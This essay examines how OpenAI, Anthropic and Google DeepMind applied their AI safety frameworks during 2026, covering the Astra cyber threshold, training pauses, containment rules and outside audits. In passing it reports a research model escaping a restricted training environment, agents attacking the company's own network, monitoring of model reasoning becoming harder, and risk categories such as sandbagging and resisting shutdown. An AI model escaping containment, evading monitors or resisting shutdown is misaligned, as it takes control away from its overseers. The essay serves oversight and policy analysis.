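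Revisions can weaken a policy without much notice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the second version of OpenAI's policy no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Fortune (2025) quotes his complaint that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the document. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks, saying it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. Neither change can be tied to a model OpenAI wanted to release, so they are poor evidence that it changed the policy to suit a launch.

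### What the frameworks say about losing control

OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is the most relevant to loss of control. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustain that pace for several months. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

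The measure of speed would give a very late warning. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. The other sign, a superhuman research scientist, could appear earlier, but people are more likely to argue about whether it has appeared.

Most of the behaviour that worries lab staff falls into what OpenAI calls research categories, which include acting alone over long periods, deliberately doing badly in tests, resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to study these categories and to consider them when it judges safeguards, but none has a threshold that triggers a halt. A model could become much better at deceiving its developers without the policy requiring OpenAI to stop developing it, as long as it stayed below Critical in the three tracked areas.

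In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. This framework lists loss of control as a risk. But OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious dangers, so the rule about halting development still depends on the three tracked areas.

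Google DeepMind addresses the subject more directly in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version covers misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut them down. The company's first safeguard is automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning. That made sense when models reasoned openly, but Google has since acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. The company has described pausing development as one possible response to a dangerous model, so it remains free to choose another response.

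The best-known promise to stop was in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that month that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

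Kaplan's reason is the usual argument for keeping a careful lab at the frontier, and some of Anthropic's critics accept part of it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, told Axios that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". Openly dropping a promise also has some merit over waiting to break it, because outsiders might rely on it in the meantime.

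But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026, it was much closer to having to give something up to keep that promise. An advance commitment is useful mainly because it still applies when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic revised the policy to fit a decision it expected to face, before it had to choose between stopping and breaking its word.

### Astra reaches the threshold

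OpenAI faced that kind of choice on the evening of 6 August, when it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model meets that threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

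OpenAI applied the rule cautiously by treating "cannot rule out" as a reason to act, when it could have waited until it was sure. It also did not redefine the threshold to keep Astra below it. The company said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, "as required by" the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so a government order doesn't seem to explain the delay.

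OpenAI's response was milder than the framework's rule for a Critical model, which is to halt further development until the company has specified the safeguards it needs. OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls and continued the rest. It can reply that it had not yet established that Astra was Critical. But the framework also requires extra safeguards during the development of models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the threshold, so doubt about Astra's status did not excuse the company from acting.

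In April 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it hadn't done so when Astra arrived. On 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also linked the rewrite to Astra nearing the threshold.

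On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gave strong evidence for this. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that could take over the browser and run commands on the computer when somebody opened a web file.

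In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The company therefore never officially regarded Astra as Critical and its safeguards as inadequate at the same time, which is the situation in which the rule to halt would have been hardest to avoid. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had not published a release date beforehand, so it is impossible to say how much of that time was delay.

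The decision to release Astra illustrates the critics' concern about the framework. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of forbidden requests for hacking help that users had disguised to get past its safeguards. That was a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59%, and OpenAI also used other software to monitor for misuse. But nobody outside the company could have said in July whether 91.5% would be enough, because the framework set no required rate. OpenAI chose the threshold before Astra existed, but decided what safeguards were sufficient when the model was nearly ready to sell.

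OpenAI had a lot to gain from selling Astra. According to Fortune (2026), the company regarded sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. These customers wanted the same abilities that made Astra dangerous. OpenAI at first gave its strongest cybersecurity features only to a small group of testers, a real but temporary commercial sacrifice. By 5 November it had announced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for this market, according to the list of announcements on its *Safety* page.

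The policy changed when and how OpenAI released Astra, but there is no sign that it came close to stopping the release. Without a threshold written in advance, OpenAI would have had less reason to announce that its next product might be dangerous, and staff who wanted more time would have had less support for their case.

### What the pauses covered

OpenAI paused several kinds of work in the summer and autumn of 2026, and reports sometimes treat these pauses as one. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each activity before letting it resume. The better-known pause was a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, which OpenAI disclosed on 18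 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The table lists the main delays, along with the one at Anthropic that Amodei disclosed.

| What the company held back | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | For two weeks after the Hugging Face attack | Mainly the attack |
| OpenAI: Astra work that didn't meet new security controls | From 7 August | The Critical threshold |
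| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The attack and the threshold |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model that reached the internet |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, disclosed on 30 November | Security and alignment work |

A written threshold clearly caused one of these five delays and contributed to another. The other three followed an incident or a safety judgement that no published threshold appears to have forced. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested another motive to Axios, arguing that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A company that slows down to keep its staff or avoid a second public embarrassment would look much the same from outside as one following a rule.

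OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring in its August measures used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, though this varied widely. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs also stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She describes pacing as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes.

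OpenAI seems to have given itself too little time to improve its containment. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place. On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused training again. The escape shows that OpenAI's containment still had a gap after weeks of work on it, but not that OpenAI was wrong to restart its largest run, because a different model may have been responsible. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* also said that the company's kill switch had failed.

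During this second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rule would apply to training itself, whereas most of the Preparedness Framework's requirements take effect at release unless a model is Critical. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and it was still working on a framework to put the practices into writing.

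### The rules of November

OpenAI set out firmer rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers around it. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. On 9 November, it had announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

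These rules are easier to check than a promise to minimise risk sufficiently. An assessor could order a job stopped and time how long that takes, or try to reach the internet from a training machine.

The 35 seconds start only once a person or a piece of software has triggered the stop, and in the summer that was the harder part. The staff who found agents using a message board in June, for example, let the test continue, so a fast switch would have made no difference. The automatic stop solves part of this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but it covers only a model that reaches the internet. An agent that attacked OpenAI's own network, as some did in July, might not trigger it.

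OpenAI made all of these policy changes in response to the incidents, and to its credit they made the rules stricter. The new rules will have held OpenAI back only if it follows them when no recent embarrassment makes slowing down easy. Chris Lehane of OpenAI had already claimed more than that in September, when he said the company would slow or stop systems it couldn't make safe, "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". The record supports his claim about slowing systems much better than his claim about stopping them.

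### Anthropic and "Model 2"

While OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August, arguing that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

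In the report, Anthropic also disclosed "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5 and which it had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and never means to sell. The improvement over Mythos 5 was also smaller than the one Mythos had brought earlier in the year. The decision not to release Model 2 is therefore not evidence that the company's safety policy worked.

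Model 2 is a more interesting test of how Anthropic treats models it keeps for itself. Staff were using it heavily to write code, run agents and generate data. Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of the model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. OpenAI had faced similar uncertainty about cybersecurity a week earlier, and slowed down because it couldn't rule out a more dangerous level of ability. Anthropic kept using its model, relying on a broader judgement that the risk was low.

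That judgement may have been right. But under the terms that TIME reported in February, Anthropic would have to delay only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. One analyst told Axios in August that Anthropic was more or less in the lead. If so, whether it had to slow down would depend entirely on its own estimate of the risk, and its tests had become less useful for making that estimate.

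Amodei disclosed Anthropic's later delay in pretraining in a November essay that has a section on the company's "voluntary actions". Even Anthropic, then, seems to regard its recent restraint as going beyond what its rules required. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the essay's opening as an "operational excellence theory of alignment", in which AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. The theory is also an odd basis for a safety policy, which matters most when somebody has done their job badly.

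OpenAI still had a rule to halt development at a threshold, and Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, but both companies delayed some of their work by weeks and neither stopped. This suggests that the wording of a policy should not be given much weight in explaining whether a company holds back. The wording did affect what the public learned and when. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day, whereas Amodei disclosed Anthropic's delay in an essay about legislation.

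On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

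People with such different views of the danger can all sign because the charge is mainly inconsistency. Pinker doesn't need to expect a catastrophe to think that a company that does expect one shouldn't hurry towards it. The facts behind the charge are largely correct, but they aren't unique to Anthropic, since OpenAI also aims its research at self-improving AI. Anthropic differs mainly in that it once promised to stop. It had argued in August that its commitment to scaling safely was unchanged, and it can point to the six-week delay. Those are fair answers to the claim that it has no safety policy, but not to the complaint that it now decides case by case what it used to promise in advance.

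### Checks from outside

Amodei writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. So far, such restraint has been mostly voluntary. The outside assessors whom OpenAI began admitting in November can at least report whether the company follows its own rules. OpenAI's announced arrangements include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and terms for publishing the assessors' findings. The assessors' reports would be most useful if they covered decisions as well as safeguards, for example by recording when the chief executive went ahead against the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

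The US government has asked for broader commitments through the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

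The auditors will therefore start a month before the standards are available. Financial auditors check a company's books against rules that somebody else wrote, but an AI auditor who starts in December can check only whether a company follows its own policy, and a company with a vague policy would easily pass. If the standards are specific, for instance by requiring a fixed level of evidence before a Critical model can be trained further, the auditors could supply what OpenAI's framework lacked when Astra was ready. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, and because the commitments are voluntary, an auditor who finds a breach may be unable to report it to anyone with the power to act.

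California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could cost it much more by driving away customers and investors. The law may also lead companies to make fewer and vaguer commitments, since they can be fined for breaking them. A cautious lawyer would want to remove a flat rule to halt development, for example.

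California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that no framework requires it to publish, and a judge doesn't work for the chief executive, as an advisory group does. Until a court rules, the complaint gives only the state's side of the dispute.
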